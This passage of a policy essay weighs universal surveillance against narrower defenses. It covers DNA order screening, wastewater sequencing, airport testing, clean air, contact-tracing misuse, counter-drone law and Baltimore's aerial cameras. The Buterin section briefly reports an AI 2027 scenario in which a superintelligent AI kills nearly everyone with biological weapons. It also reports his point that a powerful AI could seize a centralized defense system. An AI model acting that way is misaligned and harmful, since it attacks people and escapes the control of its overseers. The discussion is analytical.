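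These machines are also spreading to countries where the American purchasing rules have little force. DNA Script, whose machine makes short strands of DNA, has signed up distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan. The company promotes the machine as a way for laboratories to avoid long waits for foreign deliveries. Laboratories that use it also place fewer orders for suppliers to screen.

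AI can weaken the screening itself. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in *Science* in which screening software missed some proteins that AI had redesigned. The researchers ran the tests on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared, which shows that developers can repair the software quickly once someone reports a flaw. An attacker who found a flaw would have no reason to report it, so regular testing matters.

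### Power over laboratories

Hardly anyone outside biology buys synthetic DNA, and a person's orders reveal little about their politics. An official who read eight years of orders would learn which laboratories study which genes, but not who had attended a protest or spoken to a journalist. The Xinjiang platform and the phone-records program could expose a whole population's contacts, whereas screening DNA orders gives the government power mainly over scientists, universities and biotechnology companies.

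That power is considerable, because under the new policy an offender can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A separate research policy from July 2026 carries similar penalties. It requires institutions to review all their life-science research for certain risks and to monitor some work the government does not fund, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*.

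Officials could enforce these rules strictly against a university that had criticized the government and leniently elsewhere. The Trump administration used research money as leverage in 2025, when it froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard during a dispute over how the university was run. A federal judge ruled that September that the freeze was unlawful. The administration didn't need DNA records to freeze the grants, but a real paperwork violation could give officials a pretext that is easier to defend in court.

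Individuals could also become targets. In 2004, emergency workers noticed laboratory equipment in the home of Steve Kurtz, an artist whose work criticized the biotechnology industry, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. Prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained harmless bacteria through a geneticist. A judge dismissed the case in 2008. Screening records would give investigators more material for such cases, though only against people who order biological supplies.

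SecureDNA's privacy protections could also hide abuse. If outsiders cannot read the hazard list, they cannot tell whether an official has added a harmless sequence to find out who studies a lawful but unpopular subject. Independent scientists with security clearance could review additions, and researchers could have a right to appeal denied orders. A law could guarantee these checks more firmly than the current policy, which a later administration can rewrite without Congress.

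The screening system would do little to keep a government in office, even if the government badly abused it. Officials could use it to ruin a scientist's career or intimidate a university, but it would not help police find the organizers of an opposition movement unless those organizers were buying DNA. The entrenchment claim is therefore much weaker for DNA screening than for monitoring whole populations.

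### A determined group outside the chokepoint

Screening would miss attackers who obtain a pathogen without ordering DNA. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University quoted by 王, warns that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. The 2001 anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory, had sent them, though a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove it.

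If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, no check on DNA orders would have stopped him, because he already had authorized access to anthrax. Only a small group had such access. Tighter inventories, or a rule against handling the material alone, would apply to that group without requiring anyone to watch everyone else.

A group of trained biologists with their own equipment and a private source of material is much harder to stop, and this possibility has already led to demands for wider checks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that some unlicensed laboratories in the United States were discovered only by accident. It argues that AI and the spread of DNA synthesis make it unacceptable to rely on luck, and calls for active screening of biological material at borders. This would still be chokepoint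 monitoring, but border agents also choose which travelers to search. The article singles out Chinese nationals at university laboratories as a source of illicit shipments, so a search for dangerous material could easily become closer surveillance of one nationality.

Before considering surveillance of everyone, governments could close several of the gaps by extending screening to private buyers, replacing old synthesizers and paying for regular tests. The technical part is cheap. H.R. 3029, a House bill on screening standards, would authorize $5 million a year for NIST's work, according to the text on congress.wiki. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of central hardware would let SecureDNA check all the world's DNA synthesis for five years. Suppliers would also have to pay people to vet customers, but the total would be a tiny fraction of the $1.16 trillion a year for Bostrom's freedom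 tags.

These measures would miss a skilled group that needed nothing from a supplier, so the claim that surveillance is necessary remains somewhat plausible for such a group. But pervasive monitoring would still have to distinguish the group from many thousands of honest biologists. Gronvall would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which can save lives however the attackers obtained the pathogen, and even if it came from nature.

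## Detecting pathogens and protecting people without identifying anyone

Suppliers' checks would miss a skilled group that made a pathogen without ordering DNA. But to cause a pandemic, the pathogen would have to spread between people, and infected people shed viruses into sewers and breathe them into shared air. Environmental monitoring can detect the pathogen there, and passive protection can slow its spread even if nobody has noticed it. Neither prevents the release, so some people would still fall ill. The aim is to stop the outbreak while it is small.

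### Reading the genetic material in sewage

Most wastewater programs use PCR, a test that looks for a genetic sequence chosen in advance. PCR is cheap, but it misses viruses that nobody thought to test for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so in principle it can detect any virus, including a new one. This is difficult because human viruses supply only about one in 10,000 of the RNA sequences in municipal wastewater (McLaren 2026, *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*). Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewers.

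CASPER, an American sequencing network run by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and its partners, was processing wastewater from twenty cities by October 2025, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. SecureBio's detection team, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, also built software to find engineered viruses, described in its *Detecting genetically engineered viruses*. An attacker would probably start from a known virus, so the software searches for fragments that match a known virus at one end but not at the other. Such fragments also arise by accident in the laboratory, so the software raises an alert only when the same junction appears twice.

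The software raised 14 alerts in 35 billion pairs of reads from municipal wastewater. Analysts quickly dismissed 13 of them, and the other was a real engineered sequence, a harmless laboratory tool derived from HIV. That is a high rate of false alarms, but each one only took up some of an analyst's time and exposed nobody to investigation.

An attacker who knew exactly how the software worked could design a virus to evade it, so the team withheld the code. The method also does not yet work for bacteria. *Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens* (Kaufman, 2024) describes a backup that looks for any sequence whose share of the sample grows exponentially. A pathogen has to multiply to cause a pandemic, so this backup is much harder to evade, but it needs more data than the team had at the time.

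### How far an outbreak would spread before an alarm

The Nucleic Acid Observatory estimated that in a week when 1 percent of a city catches COVID-19, about one read in 7.7 million comes from the virus. Only about 1.2 percent of an engineered virus's reads would reveal the engineering. A machine that produces 25 billion pairs of reads a week would therefore find

25 billion × (1 / 7.7 million) × 0.012 ≈ 39 revealing reads

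If only one person in 1,000 caught the virus that week, it would find about four. In the team's simulations, a system of this size raised the alarm after a median of 0.2 percent of the population had caught the virus, or 2,000 people in a city of a million. In one run in ten, the figure was 0.5 percent or more. The system would cost about $1.5 million a year and take five days to process a sample. Kaufman notes that influenza leaves ten to a hundred times fewer reads than COVID-19, so an engineered flu could spread much further before being detected.

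Costs also vary widely from place to place. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, compared data from three American wastewater studies. Depending on which study's results they used, it would cost between $144,000 and $11.8 million a year per site to detect a virus like the one behind COVID-19 before 1 percent of people had caught it. It would cost from about $2 million to more than $1 billion to detect it before 0.01 percent had. Molecular probes that capture selected viruses cut the cost of this earlier detection to less than $300,000 in the two studies that used them, but they can make an unexpected virus harder to find.

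Kaufman roughly estimates that $10 million a year could pay for a system that detects a new pathogen before one person in 1,000 has caught it. Two hundred such systems would cost $2 billion a year, less than 0.2 percent of the price of Bostrom's freedom tags.

Field results are encouraging but incomplete. SecureBio (2026) reports that CASPER picked up a single case of measles in an area of more than a million people, but nobody knows how many cases it missed. Its fastest result so far took seven days from sample to notification, two more than the simulations assumed. In an outbreak that triples every five days, two extra days would raise the share of people infected from 0.2 to about 0.3 percent. AI has cut the number of flagged reads that people must review by about 80 percent.

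Nasal swabs contain far more virus than sewage does, but someone has to collect them. If one person in 1,000 is infected, a team needs about 3,000 swabs for a 95 percent chance of including an infected person. Kaufman's samplers, who approach people in busy public places, collect about 30 an hour, so 3,000 swabs would take about 100 hours.

### What airport testing has found

The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs an airport program designed to spot new variants entering the country, not to trace individuals. It takes nasal swabs from arriving international travelers and also samples aircraft wastewater and airport air. By August 2024 it had tested more than 600,000 travelers, as Friedman, Morfino and Ernst (2025) report in *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership to Launch an Airport-Based Pathogen Monitoring Program*. PCR results took one or two days and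 full genomes up to ten. The swabs are voluntary and anonymous, and the number of participants passed one million in January 2026, according to *US Air Travel Biosurveillance Program Surpasses 1 Million Participants* (2026).

The program's best recent result concerns BA.3.2, a heavily mutated COVID-19 variant. *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* (Shakya, Ma et al., 2026) reports that the variant was found in a traveler's swab in San Francisco on June 27, 2025, and in Rhode Island wastewater that November. The first U.S. patient with the variant was reported on January 5, 2026, more than six months after the swab. However, doctors now send in fewer samples for sequencing, which delays detection in patients and makes the airport program's lead look longer. South African scientists had also found the variant seven months before the San Francisco swab, so American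 laboratories already knew what to look for.

The CDC uses PCR to test airplane wastewater for selected pathogens and sequences only some of the positive samples, so it might miss a new virus. A proposed federal program, Biothreat Radar, would expand the airport testing and aim to detect novel pathogens within 24 hours. But early detection would help little if officials then took weeks to decide whether to believe the result. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) quotes an interviewee who thinks the technology is already ahead of health agencies' ability to manage it.

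McLaren and his colleagues found human viruses about 13 times more abundant in airplane wastewater than in city sewage. They estimate that sampling airplanes instead would cut the cost of the sequencing needed to detect COVID-19 in one person per 1,000 from about $1,000 to $75 per sample. However, fewer people contribute to each airplane sample, so it may miss rare infections.

*A bilateral US-UK airplane wastewater monitoring pilot* describes six months of sampling at two connected airports without any contact with travelers. A country that tests arriving planes this way can learn about an outbreak abroad even if the foreign government monitors nothing. This weakens the case for forcing other states to watch their citizens, although the warning comes only after infected people have begun to travel.

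### The transmission threshold

An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would otherwise infect three, protective measures must prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Most measures work only in certain places, so their effect is

R = R₀ × (1 − c × e)

Here R₀ is the number of people each case infects without protection, c is the share of infections that happen in protected places, and e is the share of those infections that the protection prevents.

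Ventilation replaces indoor air, and filters clean it. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that mechanical ventilation lowered students' risk of infection by at least 74 percent. At that rate, keeping an outbreak from growing would require clean air in the places responsible for 90 percent of infections, including many homes. A CDC study of elementary schools in Georgia found 39 percent fewer cases in schools that had improved their ventilation. If 39 percent were the true effect, each case would still infect 1.8 others on average, even with clean air everywhere. Both studies counted some infections that students caught outside school, so they may understate the effect of ventilation inside a room. They also compared schools that had chosen different measures and may have differed in other ways.

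Far-ultraviolet light kills germs at a wavelength that barely penetrates skin. In a room-sized test chamber, far-ultraviolet lamps removed about 98 percent of airborne bacteria. Results may be weaker in occupied buildings, since people also infect one another at close range and in rooms without lamps. A randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in Australian nursing homes found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure.

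Respirators, which seal against the face and filter the air a person breathes, require no changes to buildings. American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted N95 respirator cuts the wearer's exposure by 90 percent. But it is hard to get people to wear them. In a large randomized trial in Bangladesh, a campaign for ordinary masks raised their use from 13 to 42 percent and reduced confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by about 9 percent.

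Combining clean air with respirators could still bring R below 1. If clean air covered the places where half of infections happen and prevented 74 percent of them, R would fall from 3 to 1.89. If people also wore respirators during 60 percent of their remaining exposure, and the respirators prevented 80 percent of infections during that time, R would fall to 0.98. The respirator figures are hypothetical, and 60 percent is more than the Bangladesh campaign achieved, but a disease much deadlier than COVID-19 would give people a stronger reason to wear one.

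Vaccines take longer. The first volunteer received a trial dose of a COVID-19 vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but Western regulators didn't authorize a vaccine until eleven months after publication. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut this to 100 days. Suppose a city raises the alarm when 0.2 percent of its people have caught a disease, each round of infection takes five days, and people who recover are immune. With R at 3, about 15 percent would have caught it 20 days after the alarm. If protective measures lowered R as soon as the alarm sounded, the share infected by day 100 would depend heavily on how far R fell.

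| R after the alarm | Share of the city that has caught the disease by day 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 percent |
| 1.0 | 2.6 percent |
| 1.2 | 17 percent |
| 1.9 | About 75 percent |

Cities would need much of their protection in place before an attack. They could hand out stockpiled respirators within days and set up portable filters within weeks, but refitting ventilation across a country would take years.

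### Buterin's argument for defense without universal surveillance

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes such defenses part of a general political argument that better defensive technology and decentralized power support each other. In his view, free and decentralized societies can survive when defense is easy, but when it is hard, people fight until the strongest rules, or someone offers protection and stays in charge permanently. He cites Bostrom's freedom tags as an example of centralized control in the name of safety, and objects that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. One of his examples is the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that COVID-19 is airborne.

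He illustrates the alternative with an imagined outbreak in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers detect the new virus after a software update. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when their tester finds the virus nearby and stay home when they test positive. R falls below 1, and the outbreak disappears within two months. People share their test data through cryptographic methods that limit what anyone can learn about them.

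Buterin put numbers on these defenses in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, includes a branch in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with quietly spreading biological weapons. Buterin replies that a world with AI that powerful would also have much better defenses. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, telling infected people immediately to quarantine could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defenses in the airways could cut it 1.5-fold, for a combined factor of 18. The table compares these guesses with the combination based partly on measured effects, for pathogens that would otherwise infect 3, 6 or 18 people per case. Eighteen is the top of the usual range for measles.

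| Measures | R₀ = 3 | R₀ = 6 | R₀ = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air for half of infections, plus respirators | 0.98 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Buterin's air and immune defenses | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Buterin's defenses with quarantine | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.0 |

Even on his optimistic numbers, stopping a pathogen as contagious as measles depends on infected people staying away from others. Unlike the first two rows, the third requires someone to know who is infected, even if only the infected person knows.

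Buterin also argues that universal surveillance cannot work in a world without a dominant power, and that a powerful AI could take over a centralized defense and use it to attack. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". That approach fits a multipolar world well, because one country's air filters don't threaten other countries.

Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* applies only partly to small actors. He argues that even partial defenses would deter an AI that already holds a strong position, because a failed attack could lose it that position. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual has no such position to lose. But a small group has far fewer resources than a superintelligent AI, so weaker defenses might be enough to contain what it releases.

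### Stealthy pathogens and slow deployment

Kaufman worries most about a pathogen like an airborne HIV, which could infect much of the population before anyone felt seriously ill. Doctors would notice nothing during that time, and a system that watched for suspicious behavior would have to catch the attackers before the release. Sequencing could still find the pathogen if infected people shed enough of it, and the disease's slow progress would leave more time to respond. Clean air would reduce its spread even if every detector missed it.

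This strategy works less well against very contagious pathogens, because they leave little time to respond after an alarm and transmission must be cut further to stop them. An attacker could also release a pathogen in several cities at once, or choose one like anthrax that does not spread between people. Sequencing sewage would do little against anthrax, but filters would reduce exposure indoors, and the harm would be limited to people exposed to the release.

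Deployment is the most serious weakness. In the 2024 interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin complains that experts agree on the value of cleaning indoor air, yet hardly anyone is doing it. He says many useful defenses need "zero authoritarianism" and at most about $5 billion of government money, a figure he does not break down. That may be enough to develop the technologies, but installing them in most of the world's buildings would surely cost far more. In *My response to AI 2027*, he concedes that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. He relies on future AI to install them quickly, but a small group could attack before that happens.

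The claim that surveillance is necessary is therefore still partly right for highly contagious pathogens in the years before these defenses are widespread. But if the defenses can push R below 1, a release would no longer threaten civilization, and police would not have to stop all but one in 12,000 attempts.

### What sewage can reveal about people

A sample from a treatment plant mixes waste from so many people that finding a virus in it doesn't identify anyone. Sampling smaller groups gives people less privacy. In August 2020, the University of Arizona found the COVID-19 virus in sewage from one dormitory, tested all 311 people there and found two infected students without symptoms. This was good for public health, but it shows how quickly a building's sewage can lead to individuals. CASPER's sampling sites include several New York hospitals. At one site, it detected an engineered virus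 that SecureBio traced to vaccine development work there.

Sewage tests can also reveal more than disease. Police in the Chinese city of Zhongshan have tested wastewater for drugs to help find a drug manufacturer. Metagenomic sequencing adds another risk because it reads human DNA along with everything else. McLaren found that human sequences, like viruses, were more abundant in airplane wastewater. University of Florida researchers studying sea turtles showed in 2023 that they could recover human DNA from water, sand and air, some of it complete enough to indicate ancestry.

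To limit these risks, laboratories could delete human sequences before storing or publishing data, and governments could require each sampling site to cover a minimum number of people. Health officials might need exceptions during an outbreak, so an outside body would have to approve each exception and make sure it ends.

### When pandemic data reached the police

After an alarm, health workers may need to identify infected people and their contacts. Several governments collected this information during COVID-19 and then used it for other purposes.

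Singapore's ministers said data from the country's TraceTogether app would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, the government told parliament that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and police had already used it in a murder case. A law passed the next month limited police access to seven categories of serious crime. Police in Western Australia obtained records from the state's check-in app while investigating a murder, and the state parliament banned such access in June 2021. German law reserved data from the Luca check-in app for health offices, but police in Mainz obtained the details of 21 restaurant guests through the local health office while investigating a death.

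The abuse in China was openly political. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes of 1,317 bank customers red while many of the customers were trying to protest over frozen savings. A red code barred a person from public transport and most public places. After an outcry, the authorities punished five officials.

These cases show function creep within months, in democracies as well as in a dictatorship. They give only limited support to the entrenchment claim, because legislators in Singapore and Western Australia restricted the police, and even the Chinese authorities gave way in Zhengzhou. But the Zhengzhou officials needed no new technology to stop a protest, because a quarantine system that can confine infected people can also confine anyone its operators label as infected.

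Contact tracing can be done without a central database of who met whom. Apple and Google designed a system in which phones exchange random codes over Bluetooth. When someone tests positive and agrees to share their codes, other phones download them and check for a match, so there is no such database for police to request. But the system also gives health officials no way to check whether people stay home, and for a very contagious disease they might demand names and enforcement.

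Clean air would reduce the share of infections that quarantine and other measures must prevent. If each case would otherwise infect three people, those measures must prevent 67 percent of infections to stop the outbreak from growing, but only 47 percent of the remaining infections if clean air has already lowered that number to 1.89. A government that waits for an outbreak before cleaning the air in buildings will have to rely more on tracking people, when citizens are frightened and least likely to object.

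## Identifying drones and the power to bring them down

Sensors can scan the sky for drones without first choosing people to watch, much as laboratories test sewage for a virus. But most drones have a pilot nearby, and finding that person is often the simplest way to end a flight. Some defenses detect only the drone, while others lead police to its pilot.

### What a drone broadcasts

Since September 2023, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, has required most drones to transmit identifying information while they fly. The rule, called Remote ID, covers registered drones that weigh more than 0.55 pounds. It exempts flights indoors, in netted enclosures and in certain areas the FAA has set aside.

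A new drone must continuously broadcast a unique identifier, its position, altitude and speed, the location of its controls, the time, and any emergency, such as a low battery. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the takeoff point instead of the location of the controls. Anyone within range can read these messages with a smartphone app, as Judge Pillard (2022) explains in *Brennan v. Dickson*, the main court ruling on these Remote ID requirements.

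The messages contain an identifier, usually the drone's serial number, but no name. The FAA can match the serial number to the owner's name and contact details in its registration records. As Pillard reads the rule, only the FAA may make that match, and only for airspace safety and security. It may pass the result to police when the information is relevant to an FAA enforcement case. The FAA's internal *Remote ID Talking Points* (2024) describe broader access, listing law enforcement agencies alongside the FAA.

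Police often don't need the name, because the broadcast tells them where the pilot is standing. It tells an angry neighbor the same thing.

### The privacy challenge in Brennan v. Dickson

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owns a drone shop, asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to strike down the rule. He argued that it violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches because it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. Because he challenged the whole rule before anyone had used it against him, he had to show that it would be unconstitutional in every application.

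A three-judge panel rejected the challenge in July 2022. Pillard wrote that people who fly drones outdoors generally cannot expect to keep the aircraft's location private. The rule also requires owners to install a transmitter but does not direct police to monitor it. She contrasted the short local broadcasts with two cases in which the Supreme Court had found a search, one in which the government obtained 127 days of a suspect's cellphone locations and another in which it tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. According to an FAA survey, recreational pilots fly about seven times a month for a total of 94 minutes, or about 0.2 percent of the month.

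The lack of a central record also mattered. The FAA first proposed that private companies use the internet to log every drone flight and store the data for the agency. It dropped that plan, and the final rule does not authorize anyone to accumulate flight data for police to search later.

The court did not decide whether particular uses of Remote ID, such as continuous tracking of one pilot or broadcasts that reveal what someone is doing at home, would be unconstitutional. Pillard accepted that government collection of the data might one day violate a pilot's rights, but thought extended tracking was impractical because a receiver must be close to the drone.

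The limited range is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Brennan put it at about a mile. At that range, 31 receivers in an ideal pattern could cover Baltimore's 81 square miles of land, and a police department or a company could store everything they picked up. The log would show where and when hobbyists fly, but almost nothing about people who don't own drones.

### Finding a drone that does not broadcast

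Remote ID works best against careless pilots. A hobbyist who strays over a stadium has usually bought a drone that broadcasts automatically, so police can find the pilot and end the flight. An attacker can build a drone without a transmitter, disable the transmitter on a purchased one, or send false messages. Remote ID still helps police somewhat against attackers, because it lets them quickly identify most of the harmless drones and concentrate on any that aren't broadcasting. But police need another way to detect those drones.

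| Means of detection | What it picks up | What it can capture about bystanders | Does it work on a silent drone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote ID receiver | The drone's broadcast | Nothing, though it locates the pilot | No |
| Radio receiver | Signals between drone and pilot | Video from the drone, and sometimes other people's signals | No |
| Radar | Reflections from objects | No faces or conversations | Yes, but birds and buildings can confuse it |
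| Visible-light or infrared camera | Images | Images of people in view | Yes, with a clear line of sight |
| Microphone | Motor and propeller noise | Possibly speech | Yes, at short range |

Radio receivers raise the most legal questions, because intercepting a drone's signals can violate the Wiretap Act. The Code of Federal Regulations (2026) now allows state and local police to intercept a drone's control signals. Video counts as a control signal if the pilot is steering by it because other navigation data are unavailable or insufficient. That video may show a crowd or someone's garden. Police must delete irrelevant material as soon as practicable, but they may keep what is relevant to law enforcement or national security. They must generally delete control signals within 180 days, with exceptions for investigations, litigation, ongoing security operations and legal duties to retain them.

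The counter-drone rules restrict the interception of a drone's signals, but they don't cover radar, cameras or microphones, because police don't need the new legal authority to use them. This is reasonable for radar, but a camera on a stadium roof can also record the faces of thousands of people below, and the 180-day limit does not apply to its recordings. Other laws still apply, including the Fourth Amendment.

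### Who may bring a drone down

Once police have found a hostile drone, they can jam its radio link, take control of it, catch it in a net or shoot it down. For most of the past decade, only a few federal agencies could lawfully do this in the United States, because federal law treats a drone as an aircraft and protects its communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions to Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) describes how Congress widened this power. A 2018 law let the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security act against drones that threatened designated facilities. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense bill, extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies.

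The act also broadened the federal power. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, the two federal departments may now intercept signals or bring down a drone when necessary "to enforce the law, protect the public," or counter a credible threat to a designated facility. The first two grounds require neither a designated facility nor a credible threat. State and local police, by contrast, need a credible threat, and the regulations forbid them to use the power solely to collect evidence for a prosecution.

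Local officers also need federal certification. Training to detect drones takes about an hour online, while training to disable them takes two weeks at an FBI center in Alabama, according to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule* (2026). Officers must notify air traffic controllers within five minutes of activating equipment to disable a drone and report the action to federal authorities within 48 hours. By July 1, 2026, the center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. Of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies, the government expects about 1,500 to qualify to detect drones within two years, but only 150 to qualify to disable them.

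Jamming can cut off bystanders' calls, though it doesn't record anyone. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed qualifying agencies to use approved equipment nationwide for 180 days, until about the end of December. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, asked the FCC to reconsider, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes its objections. CTIA wants jamming to begin with a monitored pilot program, and wants police to notify or coordinate with affected wireless companies before jamming. It also argues that Congress never exempted local police from the federal ban on interfering with licensed radio signals.

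A more political danger is that police could use these powers to avoid being filmed. During the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, over a police officer's killing of Michael Brown, the FAA restricted flights over 37 square miles at the request of local police, who cited safety. But the Associated Press later obtained recordings in which an FAA manager said the real purpose was to keep the media out.

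Under the 2026 regulations, flying in restricted airspace can be a sign of a credible threat, and one strong sign can be enough. An officer could therefore cite a flight restriction to bring down a journalist's drone over a protest. The regulations forbid officers from treating free expression as evidence of a threat or using the power "solely" to disrupt it. But an officer who also has a plausible safety reason can claim that disruption was not the sole purpose.

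Congress kept some control. It will receive regular reports on how local agencies use the power, which expires at the end of September 2031 for the federal departments and at the end of December 2031 for local agencies. Congress will have to vote to renew it, though by then many agencies will have bought equipment and trained staff.

### The 2026 World Cup

The first large test was the men's soccer World Cup in June and July 2026. All 78 matches held in the United States had counter-drone technology, according to ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026). The FAA imposed nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions over stadiums, fan festivals, hotels and training sites, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Successful Counter-Drone Efforts Helped Keep Millions of Fans Safe During FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026).

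By July 15, the FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones, and it seized more than 700 during the World Cup, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026). FBI director Kash Patel said there were no major security incidents.

Agents relied on Remote ID to find pilots on the ground. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Federal agents target unauthorized drones flying over FIFA World Cup venues* describes the pilots in Atlanta, where agents seized 95 drones, as hobbyists. The operation was a good test of whether police can stop careless people who broadcast their position. It is much weaker evidence about attackers, because nobody knows how many drones that weren't broadcasting went undetected, and no armed drone is known to have tried to reach a match.

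The FBI announced in mid-June that it had foiled a plan to attack a martial arts event at the White House, apparently with drones carrying explosives. Gulf News' *More than 1,000 drones detected since start of World Cup* (2026) reports the announcement but not how the FBI learned of the plan. Whether the case supports the claim that surveillance is necessary depends heavily on whether the FBI relied on a tip from an acquaintance, a watch on known suspects or a search of everyone's messages.

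France had a similar experience on a smaller scale. During the 2024 Paris Olympics, the authorities detected more than 350 drone incursions and made 81 arrests, or about one for every four incursions, Gulf News reports, citing the French National Assembly. The French counted arrests and the Americans counted seizures, so the figures don't show which country was better at finding pilots. Neither country's drone count includes drones that the sensors missed.

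Neither operation required police to monitor a whole population. Sensors can detect drones above a stadium or power plant, and police need to identify only the pilot of a drone that enters the site's airspace. But no government could afford this protection for every school, market and street. The United States spent several hundred million dollars on the tournament's counter-drone effort. If it spent $300 million, that would be about $3.8 million per match, though the money also protected other sites.

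### Autonomous drones launched close to the target

An autonomous drone can fly to its target without a pilot's radio signals. Police then have no control link to detect, jam or take over, and no transmission that reveals where the attacker is. Jamming satellite navigation may still throw the drone off course, but this also fails if the drone navigates by comparing camera images with a stored map. Radar, cameras and microphones remain useful if they detect the drone soon enough.

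The time available depends on where the attacker launches it. At 20 meters per second, a drone takes

5,000 m / 20 m/s = 250 seconds from five kilometers away

500 m / 20 m/s = 25 seconds from half a kilometer away

Officers would have 25 seconds to notice the drone, decide whether it was a threat and stop it. They might need an automatic interceptor, in which case software would decide whether to fire over a crowd. Roofs and nets would help without requiring a decision.

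A short flight also means that the attacker must be close. A circle with a radius of five kilometers covers about 79 square kilometers, but one with a radius of half a kilometer covers only 0.8. Police cannot search the larger area before every match, but they can check parked vans and rooftops in the smaller one. Sensors can therefore cover distant launches while guards cover nearby ones. The guards' checks do require watching people, since anyone near the stadium may have to open a vehicle or explain a large box. But the checks can end with the event and need not produce a permanent record.

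Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 shows how effective a nearby launch can be. Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them close to the bases and launched them from there. Russia's extensive domestic surveillance did not stop the operation, even though it took about 18 months to prepare, partly inside Russia. Surveillance might still work against amateurs, because an intelligence service is far more skilled than most small groups.

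Attackers who strike an ordinary street are harder to stop, because no sensors or guards protect it. Only police work before the launch could prevent such an attack, so among drone attacks, this kind best supports the necessity claim. But one drone usually harms only people near its target, so the defense doesn't need the near-perfect reliability that Bostrom demands against a pathogen that could kill billions. Controls on explosives and investigations of specific suspects could reduce the number of attacks without monitoring everyone. The case for wider surveillance would be stronger if a small group could launch thousands of autonomous drones at once, since the harm would grow with the size of the swarm.

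### Baltimore's cameras overhead

Aerial surveillance of a city collects a very different record from a system that scans the sky for drones. In 2020, Baltimore's police hired a company called Persistent Surveillance Systems to photograph the city from small planes for six months. The planes flew at least 40 hours a week, during the day. Their cameras took about one picture a second, each covering up to 32 square miles, and together could photograph roughly 90 percent of the city at a time. The company kept the pictures for 45 days, or longer if police needed them for a case.

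A single plane taking one picture a second for 40 hours a week would produce about 926,000 pictures in 45 days. A person appeared only as a dot. After a shooting, analysts could find the dots near the scene and follow them backward and forward in time. If a dot entered a house, police could guess who it was from the address, and if it passed a street camera or license-plate reader, they might get a face or a registration number. The planes did not fly at night, but analysts could again pick out someone who left the same house on several mornings.

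Local activists sued, and in June 2021 the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, ruled eight to seven that the program violated the Fourth Amendment. Chief Judge Roger Gregory's opinion in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* relied on the same cellphone case that Pillard would later distinguish from Remote ID. The majority held that looking at the data was a search because police could use the pictures to deduce people's identities, habits and associations from their movements. The limits on resolution and flying hours did not change this, because police could fill the gaps from other sources.

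The dissenting judges argued that the program tracked people only for short periods, showed them as anonymous dots, and might help a city with one of the country's highest murder rates. Baltimore used the pictures only to investigate serious crimes such as murder and armed robbery, but the cameras had to record everyone to follow the few who later became suspects. A change of policy would have let police use the same pictures to trace everyone who left a protest or visited a journalist.

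The flights had ended in October 2020, and the city had canceled the contract before the court ruled, so the case shows that courts and local officials could correct a powerful surveillance system. But the vote was close, and the decision binds federal courts in only five states.

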